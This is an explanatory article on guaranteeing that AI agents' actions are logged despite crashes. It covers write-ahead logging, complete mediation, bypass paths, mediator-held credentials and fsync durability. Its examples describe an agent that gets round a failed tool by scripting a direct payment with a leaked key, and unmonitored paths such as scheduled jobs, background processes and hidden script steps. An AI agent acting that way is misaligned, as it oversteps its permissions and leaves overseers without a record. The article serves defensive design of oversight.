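# Guaranteeing that every AI agent action is recorded even when systems crash

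## What a complete record means and how a crash can break it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to issue a refund or delete a file it writes a *tool call*, a request to run a named operation with given arguments. The surrounding program, which Joshi (2026) calls a harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, runs the operation and passes the result back, and the cycle repeats until the work ends. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". A *mediator* between the agent and its tools decides whether to permit each call and writes the log. Designers also call it a governance layer, a broker or a policy decision point.

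Some calls only read data, while others have an *effect*, meaning a change outside the mediator. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, gives examples such as a payment, a sent message, a deleted file and a new record in someone else's system. These changes often can't be undone because the agent does not own the systems that hold them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey had any rollback mechanism.

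An overseer who was not watching has to work from the log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, it does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. A log entry can also omit details an auditor needs. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a database call logged without its query or the data it returned. An auditor can see that the agent called the database but cannot reconstruct what it did there. A useful record of a refund needs the amount, recipient and order number, as well as the name of the tool.

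*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent asks to refund 450 dollars, the mediator allows it, and the payment service pays. The log's database then crashes and loses everything it received in the final seconds, including the record of the refund. After the restart, an auditor trying to find out who authorized the refund finds no entry and no sign that one is missing.

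### The timeline of one action

The refund passes through seven steps.

1. Proposal: the model writes a call to the refund tool, with the order number and the amount.
2. Decision: the mediator checks the call against its rules and allows it.
3. Intention record: the mediator writes a log entry that names the exact call and the decision permitting it.
4. Execution: the mediator sends the request to the payment service.
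5. Effect: the payment service moves 450 dollars.
6. Reply: the service's confirmation travels back.
7. Result record: the mediator writes a second entry that states what happened.

Real systems divide these records slightly differently. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Meta whose log has a separate type of entry for nearly every step. One component appends an intention, others append votes on whether it is safe, and another appends a commit or an abort. An executor runs the action and appends a result only after a commit. An intention with no commit is a proposal that has not yet been approved, so the intention and its commit together serve the purpose of the single intention record in the list above.

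The problem occurs between steps 4 and 7, because the payment service and the log are separate systems. Even in the log-based agent runtime that *L3M* (2026) describes, an effect and the record of its result "remain two operations", so a crash can always happen between them.

### When to write

The records that survive a crash depend on when the mediator writes them. It can log after acting, writing one entry once the reply arrives. It can log in the background, keeping entries in memory until a separate task sends them to the log every few seconds, without making the action wait. Or it can log before acting, making the intention record *durable* before it sends the request and adding a result record later. A record is durable if it survives the failures the designer has named. The table assumes that the mediator's own process crashes.

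| Moment of the crash | In the world | Log after acting | Log in the background | Log before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request leaves | No refund | Nothing | Usually nothing | Nothing, or an intention record for a refund that never ran |
| While the request is on its way | The refund may still go through | Nothing | Usually nothing | Intention record, outcome unknown |
| After the money moves, before the result record | 450 dollars paid | Nothing | Usually nothing | Intention record, outcome unknown |
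| A second after the action ends | 450 dollars paid | Full record | Nothing, if the entries were still in memory | Intention record and result record |

Logging after acting lets every entry state a known outcome. But if the agent crashes before writing the entry, the log has no entry for the 450-dollar refund whether or not the money moved, so an agent that relies on the log after a restart may well issue the refund again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of agents that recover by returning to an earlier saved state, describes the same problem with a cloud credential. The agent requests a new credential, the service creates it, and the agent fails before recording its identifier. After being restored to its earlier state, the agent requests and receives a second credential. The first still exists, but the agent's restored state has no record of it.

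Background logging is common because it barely slows the agent. The AI developer Anthropic documents it for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Once an operator turns on the export, the software sends traces and log events every five seconds by default, and anything still in the buffer is lost if the process is killed first. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent carries on and the software drops the data without an error, unless the operator has turned on diagnostics. These losses are acceptable for tracking speed and cost, but the same page also suggests forwarding the events to a security platform as a "per-user audit trail", which lost events would leave incomplete. At ten tool calls a second, a crash could lose about fifty finished actions from a five-second buffer.

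Shortening the delay between confirming a write and forcing it to disk reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Shaw tested a database that confirmed each write slightly before forcing it to disk, and killed it five times. Seven decisions that clients had already received were lost, at least one in each run, and all seven were from within a tenth of a second of the kill.

Several designs log an action before taking it. Joshi's harness writes any call with side effects to its log before the tool starts. *L3M* stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process. In *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026), a broker writes an attempt record before it sends the call, so that a crash leaves a visible attempt with no result. All of them apply the write-ahead rule from databases, which requires a record to be durable before the change it describes begins.

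A crash under this design leaves *in-doubt actions*, which have an intention record but no result record. There can be no more of them than there were calls in progress at the time of the crash. LogAct allows one in-progress intention per agent, so a crash leaves at most one in-doubt action per agent. Background logging is much worse, because the damage grows with the length of the logging delay and there is no list of what to check.

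More detailed records leave fewer outcomes unknown. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, separates three situations after a crash. If there is no durable intention, no effect began through that operation. If there is an intention and the runtime can certify that the request never went out, recovery can safely abandon it. If sending may have begun, the outcome stays unknown. A single intention record cannot distinguish the last two cases. Joshi reports this weakness in their own harness, where a call that never started is still marked "outcome unknown" after a crash.

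### Three guarantees that can fail separately

"Every action is in the log" runs together several promises. It helps to give them names.

The *intention guarantee* is that every effect has an intention record. It must hold at every instant, including during a crash, because later repair cannot be relied on to recreate a record that was never written. Logging before acting is enough to ensure this for calls that go through the mediator, because no such request is sent until its record exists. It does not cover calls that bypass the mediator.

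The *outcome guarantee* is that every intention record eventually gets a true outcome. After a crash, the restarted mediator has to find out what happened rather than guess, so the outcome may be recorded late. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), which examines duplicate side effects in agents, notes that an agent sees only an acknowledgement, a time-out or an error, plus whatever it can read back afterwards. A refund request can time out whether or not the refund went through. If the mediator marks every time-out "failed", every record will get an outcome, but some will be false. If the outside service offers no way to check, the outcome may never be known.

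The *no-false-records guarantee* is that the log holds at most one intention record per action, and none for a call that no agent made. Timeouts can create duplicates. In one of Shaw's tests, the client library stopped waiting for the slow decision service after two seconds, ran the call and recorded it, but the service still went on to record a decision for the same call. This happened to 65 calls. Neither record was false, but anyone adding up the two sets would have counted those calls twice.

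Zhao takes a related distinction from the financial auditing standard ISA 315, in which *completeness* means that every event has a record and *occurrence* means that the recorded events happened. An intention record for a refund that never ran satisfies occurrence if it is read as "the mediator permitted this refund", but not if it is read as "the customer received 450 dollars".

None of this guarantees that the refund happens only once. If the agent repeats the call after a restart, and both calls pass through the mediator, the log can hold two correct intention records with two correct results while the customer has 900 dollars. An experiment in *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud and local machines, shows that the final output can be correct even when actions have been repeated. The experimenters crashed an agent just after an outside service had committed the third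 of six stages, before the agent could record it, and compared four ways of recovering. All 24 runs ended with the correct output, but the service's database held 174 effects instead of the 144 expected at one per stage.

### The smaller fault

Logging an action before taking it can leave a record of something that never ran, but it prevents an *unrecorded effect*. Shaw calls the first kind of error the "safe direction".

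An intention record with no result is preferable to an unrecorded effect, mostly because it leaves something to investigate. It gives an order number, an amount and a time, which someone can check with the payment service in a short, bounded search. An unrecorded effect leaves nothing to look up, and Zhao points out that no field in a log reveals an event that was never written. The refund would come to light only if someone compared the log with a second source, such as the bank's own statement. The restarted agent is in the same position as the auditor. It can stop and check if it finds an intention record, but otherwise it has no reason not to pay again.

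The smaller fault still causes problems, and it was not rare in Shaw's main experiment. Over 155,946 requests, most of them in runs with an injected failure, no decision that reached a client was missing from the log. But 287 requests had a recorded decision and no answer, one had a recorded decision although the service refused it, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client library's two-second limit. A client set to refuse calls when it has no timely answer would have run none of these, so Shaw concludes that the log lists decisions and not executions. Support staff who miss that distinction might tell a customer that a refund has gone out when it has not. In-doubt actions also delay work. Under the strictest policy in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, a run with an unresolved attempt waits until an operator decides what to do. These problems only require waiting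 and careful reading, though, and a later check can usually fix them.

### Which failures the guarantee covers

"Crash" covers several different events, and they destroy different things.

- Process crash: the mediator's program stops and its memory is gone. Data that it had already handed to the operating system survives.
- Power loss: the whole machine stops, and anything the operating system had not yet forced onto the disk goes too. If the machine never comes back, neither does its disk.
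- Frozen process: the program stops responding, then resumes where it left off. By then a replacement may have taken over, and both may send the same refund.
- Network partition: the components run but some cannot reach others. A machine can look dead and then reappear when the link heals.
- Full disk: everything works except writing. In Shaw's test the service went on answering for a few seconds, until it had used the last 512 kilobytes of space for records, and then refused every request.
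- Dishonest operator: someone who controls the log deletes or forges entries.

A guarantee holds only for specified failures, and two systems with the same ordering can protect against very different ones. Joshi's harness "writes" a record by handing it to the operating system, which protects the record if the process is killed but not if the power is cut. LogAct can keep its log in memory, which is not durable, in a local database, which survives a reboot but not the permanent loss of the machine, or on a remote store. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, one at a time on a single laptop, but did not test power loss and assumed an honest operator.

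Ordinary restarts can leave gaps in the record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI agents and found that most were missing a small amount of activity, apparently in part because the agents' containers had reset.

A log is complete if it records every action. An incomplete log can still be unaltered, meaning its entries are exactly as the mediator wrote them. A hash chain exposes later edits because each entry includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the one before. But if a crash erases the newest entries, the remaining chain still passes the check.

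## Making every action pass a point that records it

The intention guarantee covers only calls that reach the mediator. Suppose the refund tool returns an error and, to finish its task, the agent writes a short script that bypasses the mediator and calls the payment service directly with a key from a configuration file. The customer receives 450 dollars, but the log has no entry for the refund, even though nothing crashed and every record in the log is durable.

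*Coverage*, the share of an agent's actions that pass through the mediator, therefore limits how complete the log can be. At 95 percent coverage, about 50 of every 1,000 actions go unrecorded, and nobody can tell from the remaining records that any are missing. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining the security controls around an agent, includes a test with one direct route around the broker. The action sent by that route took effect, and every receipt on the normal route was still correct.

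### The reference monitor

This requirement is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Keeping outsiders away was not enough, because any user might be hostile and all users could run their own programs. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, must always run, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

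Under the second condition, Anderson argued, any programs that a system exempts from the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two conditions themselves. A Honeywell system of the time failed this test. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, and it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Similarly, an operator who gives an agent an unmonitored shell has to vouch for anything the shell can run.

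Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the principle its usual name, *complete mediation*, which means that the system must check every access to every object. They applied it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Recovery matters most here because a restart script that reissues unfinished refunds could easily bypass the mediator and call the payment service directly. They also required a foolproof way to identify the source of each request and were skeptical of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

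A log needs an even stricter rule about remembered checks. Even if a remembered permission is still valid, a call that uses it to skip the mediator leaves no record. In *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), an approval service signs off on one exact action in advance to save time, but a local gate still checks the final request and stores a receipt before releasing it. In a cloud test with 32 concurrent workers, early approval cut the 95th-percentile wait before release from 334 to 9.8 milliseconds. The average action took longer overall because the preparation still had to happen.

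In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to each tool call, so a broad credential issued at the start is not enough to authorize later calls. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines the agent as the model, the code that drives it, and any process that either of them starts. Mediation is complete only if none of these can act without passing the recording point. Under that definition, the refund script is part of the agent, and an operator can't attribute its actions to a separate program.

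### Fifteen paths from a decision to an effect

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) counted 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and compared eight arrangements of controls. One has no control at all. Three use a gateway, a program between the agent's harness and its *tool servers* (separate programs that offer tools). The simplest gateway handles only tool servers reached over HTTP, the second also blocks the direct route to the network, and the third also carries calls to tool servers on the same machine. Three more put the control inside the harness, using its own permission checks, those checks plus a gateway, or a policy engine at the point where the harness dispatches tools. The last puts the control in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file, start a process or use the network.

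The table groups the seven arrangements that have a control and gives the outcomes Toyoda and colleagues derived. "Depends" means the outcome varies with how the operator has connected the parts.

| Path | Gateway | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool function that changes only the harness's memory | Misses | Checks | Misses |
| File or socket operation by the harness itself | Misses | Misses | Checks |
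| Subprocess that ends with the call | Misses | Checks | Checks |
| Direct network connection | Blocks, if the exit is closed | Misses | Checks |
| Local helper, such as a database on the same machine | Misses | Misses | Checks |
| Tool server over HTTP | Checks | Checks | Checks |
| Tool server over standard input and output | Checks, if routed through it | Checks | Checks |
| Tool server over another local channel | Checks, if routed through it | Checks | Checks |
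| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Misses | Checks |
| Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Checks |
| Job handed to a scheduler or system service | Misses | Misses | Depends |
| Background process that outlives the call | Misses | Misses | Checks |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | Depends, if the exit is closed | Misses | Checks |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Misses | Checks |
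| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Misses | Misses | Checks |

Every arrangement below the kernel misses the same five of these paths, so adding a gateway to a harness check does not cover any of them.

In two of the five, the effect can come after the tool call has returned. A background process keeps running, and nothing checks what it does next. A scheduled job also runs outside the agent's process tree, because a system service starts it. If an agent added a 2 a.m. refund to the machine's job schedule, the log might hold the command that created the job, but no entry would appear at 2 a.m. A kernel control catches the job only if, when it runs, it does something the control monitors.

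The other three are less obvious. The harness may write a file or open a socket itself. Agent code may send a request to a helper on the same machine, which then acts locally or passes the request on. A tool server may also send a request back to the harness, such as one for more model output, on a channel whose controls are designed for requests from the harness to the server.

The classification may well be missing a path, because Toyoda and colleagues arrived at its 15 paths by studying real harnesses and exchanging candidate lists with two AI models. They also give the file-editing tools of the coding agent Claude Code as an example of operations that a harness cannot inspect, but say elsewhere that a tool call precedes such operations. A harness that sends its file tools through its own permission check could do better than the table indicates.

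### What the test runs measured

Toyoda and colleagues then ran each arrangement with real software. Every run attempted the same 15 actions, chosen by a fixed script rather than a model. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the software compared that with the control's records. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action and log the refusal, because a control that was still starting would have looked like one that missed everything.

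Of the 15 actions, seven were tool calls and eight were file writes, process launches, direct network connections and reads of credentials. The basic gateway recorded only the tool calls that went over HTTP. Closing the network exit also stopped the two direct connections, and routing local tool servers through the gateway let it record the remaining tool calls. The controls inside the harness covered only the seven tool calls.

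They used the policy engine from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) for the kernel position. The engine allowed six actions, denied one by killing a process launch, and missed eight, which were all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it does not monitor. This coverage is well below that in the table's kernel column, which assumes that the control monitors everything visible from the kernel. The engine also failed to load on two other kernel versions they tried.

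The harness controls and the kernel control each covered seven of the 15 actions, with no overlap. Together they would have covered 14, though no run combined them.

These results confirm only part of the table, because the workload exercised just four of the 15 paths: operations by the harness itself, direct network connections, tool servers over HTTP, and tool servers over standard input and output. The table's entries for the other 11, including scheduled jobs, background processes and sub-agents, rest only on the design analysis. "Checked" means that an action crossed a control point, and the tests did not examine whether its record would survive a crash.

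### What each recording point can see

Covering more paths usually means recording less about each one. The next table shows a 450-dollar refund made first through a normal tool call and then from the agent's own script. It assumes an encrypted connection to the payment service.

| Recording point | Refund through the tool | Refund from a script |
|---|---|---|
| Library inside the harness | Tool, amount, order number, session | The command that started the script |
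| Gateway | Tool, amount, order number | Nothing |
| Network exit | A connection to the payment service | A connection, or a blocked attempt |
| Kernel | A process that opened a connection | The script's process, its parent, the files it opened and the connection |

To find out who authorized the 450 dollars, an auditor needs one of the first two rows. The kernel's record has no amount or order number. Toyoda and colleagues note that it also doesn't identify the tool or session, and that it mixes in unrelated processes on the same machine. But of the four records, only the kernel's would show the script reading the file that contains the key.

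A gateway can hold a request until a record of the intended action is in durable storage. A kernel sensor that only observes does not delay actions, so it can provide evidence about a path but cannot guarantee that the intention was recorded first. That evidence is still useful because an overseer can compare it with the gateway's log.

A reasonable design uses the harness or a gateway for the main record, blocks all other outbound network traffic, and keeps a kernel sensor to record whatever the main record misses. Zheng and colleagues measured their kernel engine's overhead at 1.9 percent on replayed agent work and at most 8.4 percent when compiling Linux, a much heavier job. Overhead is therefore a weak reason to leave out the kernel sensor, and the effort of interpreting its records is a better one.

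### Holding the action or trusting the client

Two mediators at the same point can differ in whether they control the action. Under *enforced mediation*, the mediator sends the request itself or sits on the only route to the tool. A request it refuses never reaches the tool, and if it crashes, no new request goes out until it recovers. Under *cooperative mediation*, a library in the agent's process asks for a decision and runs the tool if the action is approved. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) offers both kinds and notes that its library would not stop a client that ignored a refusal.

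The cooperative kind can fail even when nobody is malicious. Someone may import an old version of the library, call the underlying function directly, or set a time-out after which the call goes ahead anyway. In Shaw's test, 65 calls went ahead after a time-out.

The same log entry is therefore weaker evidence under cooperative mediation. "Refused" means only that the mediator denied the request, and the refund may still have gone out. A missing intention record means only that the library did not send the mediator a request. Cooperative libraries are still useful because they are easy to add and can record functions that run inside the harness, whose calls never reach a gateway. They work well for catching mistakes in code that is meant to comply.

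### Giving the credentials to the mediator alone

An agent that has a working key to the payment service can bypass the mediator with one line of code, so the rule that agents must use the mediator is only a convention. If the mediator holds the only key, the payment service rejects the agent's direct calls, whether they come from a script, a background process or a scheduled job, and even if nobody thought to list that path.

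Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, state this as a lemma. They call the component that carries out actions the Effector, and they assume four things:

1. Lasting changes inside a declared boundary require the Effector's credentials.
2. The Effector must send an event to the recorder, and receive a sealed acknowledgment, before it commits a change.
3. No other credentials can make such changes.
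4. Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

These assumptions imply that for every change *m* inside the boundary there is an event *e* with Seal(*e*) < Commit(*m*), meaning that the recorder sealed the event before the change took place. The first and third assumptions ensure that every change goes through the Effector, the second ensures that it is recorded first, and the fourth rules out a forged acknowledgment. This extends the intention guarantee from calls that reach the mediator to every change inside the boundary.

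The proof is short, but its assumptions are hard to satisfy. A single leaked service account key violates the first or the third, and the lemma then doesn't cover changes made with that key. In 10,000 trials, Rhodes and Kang's validator rejected every trace containing a write that had skipped the gateway, but those writes appeared in the trace. A leaked key can be used to make a change that is recorded nowhere, which a validator that reads only the trace cannot detect.

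Established methods let an agent work without holding a key. In *SUDP* (2026), a protocol for delegating the use of secrets, the agent writes its normal call with a reference in place of the key. The reference carries no authority, so the agent can't use it to call the payment service directly. Once the user grants the request, the mediator inserts the real key and makes the call. The tools need no changes. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a broker that makes web requests and runs remote commands on the agent's behalf. The paper also argues for withholding keys because a model that has seen one can be prompted to reveal it, even in paraphrase, through a tool's arguments or a log.

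Credentials only help where the target requires them. An internal database that needs no login from machines on its network will accept the agent's direct calls, and the agent can delete a file in its own workspace without a key. For local files, ordinary permissions can force changes to go through the mediator if the agent runs under an account that cannot write to the protected folders and the mediator runs under one that can.

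### One record, many effects

Having the mediator hold the credentials ensures that there is a record, but one record can cover many effects. If the mediator holds the key to a server and runs any command the agent supplies, the log may contain only "ran cleanup.sh" when the script deleted 400 files and emailed a customer.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much tool-level controls miss in this way. They created 114 recorded violations of 38 rules from real software projects. In some, the agent broke the rule with a direct tool call. In others, it used a script or hid the forbidden step in a file with a harmless-looking entry point. Three tool-level controls detected between 34 and 40 percent of the violations and got almost none of the hidden cases right. The kernel engine detected 77.2 percent, and 94.7 percent after one revision of rules that had been too narrow. The experiment measured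 rule enforcement, not logging, but a control cannot log a hidden step that it does not detect.

One remedy is to offer the agent narrower tools. *CapSeal* restricts remote commands to fixed templates and named machines, so each record corresponds closely to one known effect. Wang proposes that when the receiving system accepts several changes as a single operation, the record must describe every change that matters to the policy. Under the same proposal, a mediator may not merge calls that could run separately. Wang also warns against exempting reads, because a call that looks like a read can disclose data or trigger a hidden effect.

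Other effects begin only after the call has left the mediator. *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) traces several in widely used infrastructure. An application using the messaging system NATS can approve a request for one effect, but NATS may then deliver the same work again, leading to another entry downstream. In Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, a request can be modified further after approval, so the stored object may differ from the approved one. The mediator's record of what it sent is accurate in both cases. Moving the mediator cannot extend that record into another company's systems, so the guarantee has to stop at a stated boundary, usually the request and the service's direct response.

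### Listing an agent's paths and closing them

An operator can turn all this into a procedure, to repeat whenever the agent gains a tool, a credential or a new machine.

1. **Declare the boundary.** List the effects that must have a record, such as payments, emails, database writes and changes to certain folders. Say whether each entry covers only the direct request or also what follows from it.
2. **List every interface to each effect.** *CONTINUITY* requires all equivalent interfaces to go through a broker. For payments, these might include the refund tool, the service's web interface, its command-line program and the database behind it. Include retries, background workers, and the scripts that run at startup, recovery and maintenance.
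3. **Find every credential that works there.** Search environment variables, configuration files, saved logins and the agent's memory. Issue new credentials to the mediator alone, then revoke the old ones. Moving a key without revoking it leaves any copies working.
4. **Go through the 15 paths on the actual machine.** For each one, write down whether it leads to the mediator, whether something blocks it, or whether it is open.
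5. **Close what the agent does not need.** Deny outgoing connections by default. Remove access to the job scheduler and the container service, and end all of a call's processes when the call returns. Refuse requests from tool servers unless a task depends on them.
6. **Record what has to stay open.** Use a kernel sensor for shells, local helpers and long-running processes. Mark these paths as ones where the record may come after the effect, or may lack its content.
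7. **Try to get around it.** Wang suggests making a direct call with the agent's real credentials, which should fail, and then stopping the gate and confirming that nothing goes out. Add one attempt for each path marked as closed, and compare the results with the kernel's record instead of the mediator's.

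## Making a record survive a crash

Even when every refund goes through the mediator, an intention record is useful only if it survives the crash. A program writing to a file usually gets a success message well before the data reaches the disk. Until it reaches the disk, the record is held in several kinds of memory, each of which loses its contents in a different kind of failure.

### From program memory to the disk

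The intention record for a 450-dollar refund moves through four places.

1. Program memory: the mediator builds the record here. If the mediator's process crashes, the record disappears with it.
2. The operating system's cache: a write call copies the record into the *page cache*, memory that the operating system keeps for file data. The record now outlives the mediator's process, but an operating system crash or a power cut erases it.
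3. The hardware's caches: the operating system passes the record to the drive, which usually has a small memory of its own, sometimes by way of another in the disk controller. The record now survives an operating system crash. A power cut still erases it unless a battery keeps that memory alive.
4. Stable storage: the drive writes the record to flash cells or magnetic platters. Only the loss or failure of the drive itself can now destroy it.

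The write call returns once the data is in the operating system's memory. Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* that the operating system delays sending the data to the drive because grouping writes is faster. A program that needs the data saved sooner calls *fsync*, which makes the operating system send the file's outstanding data to the drive, followed by a command to flush the drive's cache. The *fsync* call returns when the drive reports that it has finished.

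Fsync is therefore only as reliable as the drive's report. According to the *Reliability* chapter of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, many solid-state drives do not honor flush commands by default. On drives that use the common NVMe interface, a flush command also succeeds without doing anything when the drive has no active cache, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), so the success message reveals little about what the drive did.

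Enterprise drives often protect their own caches against power loss. *High-Performance DBMSs with io_uring* (2025) treats fsync as unnecessary on such drives, but its tests bypassed the page cache. A mediator that writes files normally still needs fsync to move the record from the operating system's memory to the drive. The surest way to check that records survive is to cut the power. The PostgreSQL manual recommends a script for this, diskchecker.pl, which uses a second machine to log the writes that the first has reported as safe. After the power cut, the operator can compare that log with what is on the first machine's drive.

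### Confirming a commit before or after the flush

Many mediators store their records in a database, which controls when fsync is called. PostgreSQL first writes each change to a write-ahead log, and its `synchronous_commit` setting controls when it confirms a commit to the client. By default, the setting is `on` and PostgreSQL flushes the log before confirming, but with `off` it confirms first and leaves the flush to a background process.

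The PostgreSQL manual's list of these settings, *Write Ahead Log*, gives a default interval of 200 milliseconds for that process. The wait can reach three times that, or 600 milliseconds, because the process writes whole pages where it can when the database is busy. It may also wake late on an overloaded machine. If the database crashes in the meantime, it restarts in a consistent state but without its last few transactions. Stopping the server in "immediate" mode causes the same loss.

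The PostgreSQL manual's chapter on this setting, *Asynchronous Commit*, warns that `off` "should not be used if the client will take external actions" that depend on the database remembering the transaction. Its example is a bank recording that a cash machine has paid out. A mediator that releases a refund once its record commits needs the same guarantee. Just after the bank example, the chapter says event logging does not need this guarantee, and an engineer could easily assume that an agent's log doesn't either. Shaw's database was also using asynchronous commit when it lost decisions that clients had already received.

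A program can choose the setting for each transaction, so the mediator can use a faster one for result records. If a crash erases a result record, the intention record remains and the refund becomes an in-doubt action. Result records are often at risk only briefly, because PostgreSQL recovers its log in order. Once the next intention record is safely on disk, so is every result record that committed before it.

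### Beshane's signed receipts

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) generalizes this choice. Let *A* be the moment when the system acknowledges a decision to the caller, *W* when the record reaches the operating system, and *S* when the flush completes. If *A* comes before both *W* and *S*, a crash just after *A* leaves the caller with permission to act but no record of the decision. If the order is *W*, *A*, *S*, the record survives a process crash but not a power cut. The system has to acknowledge the decision after *S* to protect the record from both.

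A system that acknowledges an action before any durable write cannot guarantee that the evidence will survive a crash. A faster queue only shortens the time in which a crash can lose the record, and a cryptographic proof cannot protect a record that has not reached storage. The argument is almost true by definition, but designers do overlook it. Beshane's own earlier paper described an asynchronous design and reported performance that its released prototype did not reproduce, so Beshane rebuilt the system.

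The new prototype answers each request with a signed receipt that identifies the request and its record, gives the record's place in the sequence, and includes a field set to either `durable=true` or `durable=false`. The prototype issues a receipt marked `durable=true` only after the flush has succeeded. A mediator built on it could hold the 450-dollar refund until it has such a receipt. A client that keeps its receipts can also detect missing records by asking the log's operator for the record matching each receipt. The field covers only one machine, and it depends on the drive carrying out the flush.

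Beshane measured how much flushing slowed the prototype on an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads. The prototype handled about 27,193 requests per second, with a median latency of 0.14 milliseconds, when it buffered records without flushing them. Flushing every record cut the rate to about 242 requests per second and raised the median latency to 16 milliseconds.

Threads spent most of those 16 milliseconds waiting their turn, because the prototype holds a lock while it flushes. The median time was about 4 milliseconds with one thread, 16 with four and 32 with eight, while the rate stayed near 243 per second. A flush on this machine therefore took about 4 milliseconds. The test covered one component on one computer, and other drives can be much faster or slower.

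### Sharing one flush among many records

A flush takes about as long for twenty small records as for one. If each flush takes 4 milliseconds and the log flushes one record at a time, it can make 1 ÷ 0.004 = 250 records durable per second. If each flush covers 20 records, the same drive can handle 250 × 20 = 5,000 per second. Databases have used this method, called *group commit*, since the 1980s.

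Group commit preserves the guarantee because every caller still waits for the flush that covers its own record. The wait can be longer, though, because a caller whose record arrives just after a flush starts must wait for that flush and then the next one. In this example, that takes almost 8 milliseconds.

According to PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration*, the first process that needs a flush becomes the leader, the others queue behind it, and the leader flushes all the records that are ready. An operator can make the leader pause so that more processes can join, but the default pause is zero. Even without a pause, records that arrive during one flush are grouped into the next. *Group Commit Self-Clocks* (2026) argues that this grouping makes tuning unnecessary above a certain load. It puts the threshold at 2,200 commits per second on one type of Amazon cloud storage and 55,000 on another. Below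 that load a pause often wastes time, so zero is a sensible setting for an agent's log.

A lock can prevent records from sharing a flush. Shaw's mediator, for example, keeps a hash chain for each customer and locks it until the commit finishes, so each customer's records must be flushed one at a time. One customer could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second if 99 percent of them had to finish within half a second. The chain only requires a fixed order, so a single writer could collect the waiting entries, link them in order and commit them together with one flush.

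A single agent that waits for each tool call to finish gains nothing from group commit, because it never has two records waiting. It hardly needs group commit anyway, since a 4-millisecond flush is short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to choose the next action. Flush time matters mainly for a mediator that serves many agents.

### How much a delay puts at risk

With background logging, the number of records at risk is roughly the rate of actions multiplied by the delay. At 30 actions per second, a crash can erase about 6 records with a delay of 0.2 seconds, 18 with PostgreSQL's 600 milliseconds, and 3,600 with a flush every two minutes. If the 6 records were all 450-dollar refunds, 2,700 dollars would have left the account with no record in the log.

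Group commit saves little time at this rate. Thirty separate 4-millisecond flushes take 0.12 seconds out of every second, so the drive could keep up without it.

### Half-written entries

Power can also fail while the drive is writing. PostgreSQL usually writes 8,192 bytes at a time, but a traditional drive stores data in 512-byte sectors, so a power cut can leave some of the 16 sectors new and the others old. Engineers call this a *torn write*. In an agent's log, it might leave an entry with the refund's order number but not its amount.

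A *checksum* makes the damage detectable. The writer computes a short number from the entry's contents and stores it with the entry, and the reader computes it again after a restart. If the two numbers differ, the entry is incomplete or corrupt. PostgreSQL stores a checksum with every record in its write-ahead log. This kind of checksum doesn't protect against tampering, because anyone who can rewrite the entry can also recompute the number.

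Beshane's prototype stores each record with its length and a checksum so that it can detect bad entries on restart. It removes an incomplete entry at the very end of the log. This is safe because the flush for that entry never finished, so no caller has a receipt marked durable for it. The prototype will not open a log that has a damaged complete entry or a gap in the sequence numbers, because real actions may well have gone ahead after those records were written. Checking 100,000 records took 0.67 seconds.

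This rule can stop a log that has lost nothing important. Drives sometimes write later sectors before earlier ones, so a power cut could leave a final entry with the right length and wrong contents. The prototype would treat that as corruption, and someone would have to investigate. For an audit log, this is better than automatically discarding unreadable entries, which could delete the record of a real refund.

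### When fsync reports an error

Fsync can also fail, for example because of a faulty sector or a dropped connection to network storage. If the program tries again, the second attempt can report success without saving anything. PostgreSQL retried failed fsyncs for 20 years before its developers learned of this problem in 2018.

Rebello and colleagues trace how this happened. Linux marks data in the page cache as "dirty" until it has written the data to the drive. When a write failed, the file system reported the error but marked the data clean anyway, so the second fsync had nothing to write and succeeded. PostgreSQL then deleted the part of its write-ahead log that held the only good copy.

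PostgreSQL's developers changed it to crash when fsync fails and rebuild its state from the log. They also applied the change to older versions back to 9.4, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*. After a failed fsync, FreeBSD keeps the data marked as unwritten, so a retry tries to write it again. On the OpenZFS file system, fsync waits, possibly forever, instead of failing, though Despair Labs' *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail (and what happens when it does)* (2024) describes rare cases in which fsync returned success when the data was not on disk.

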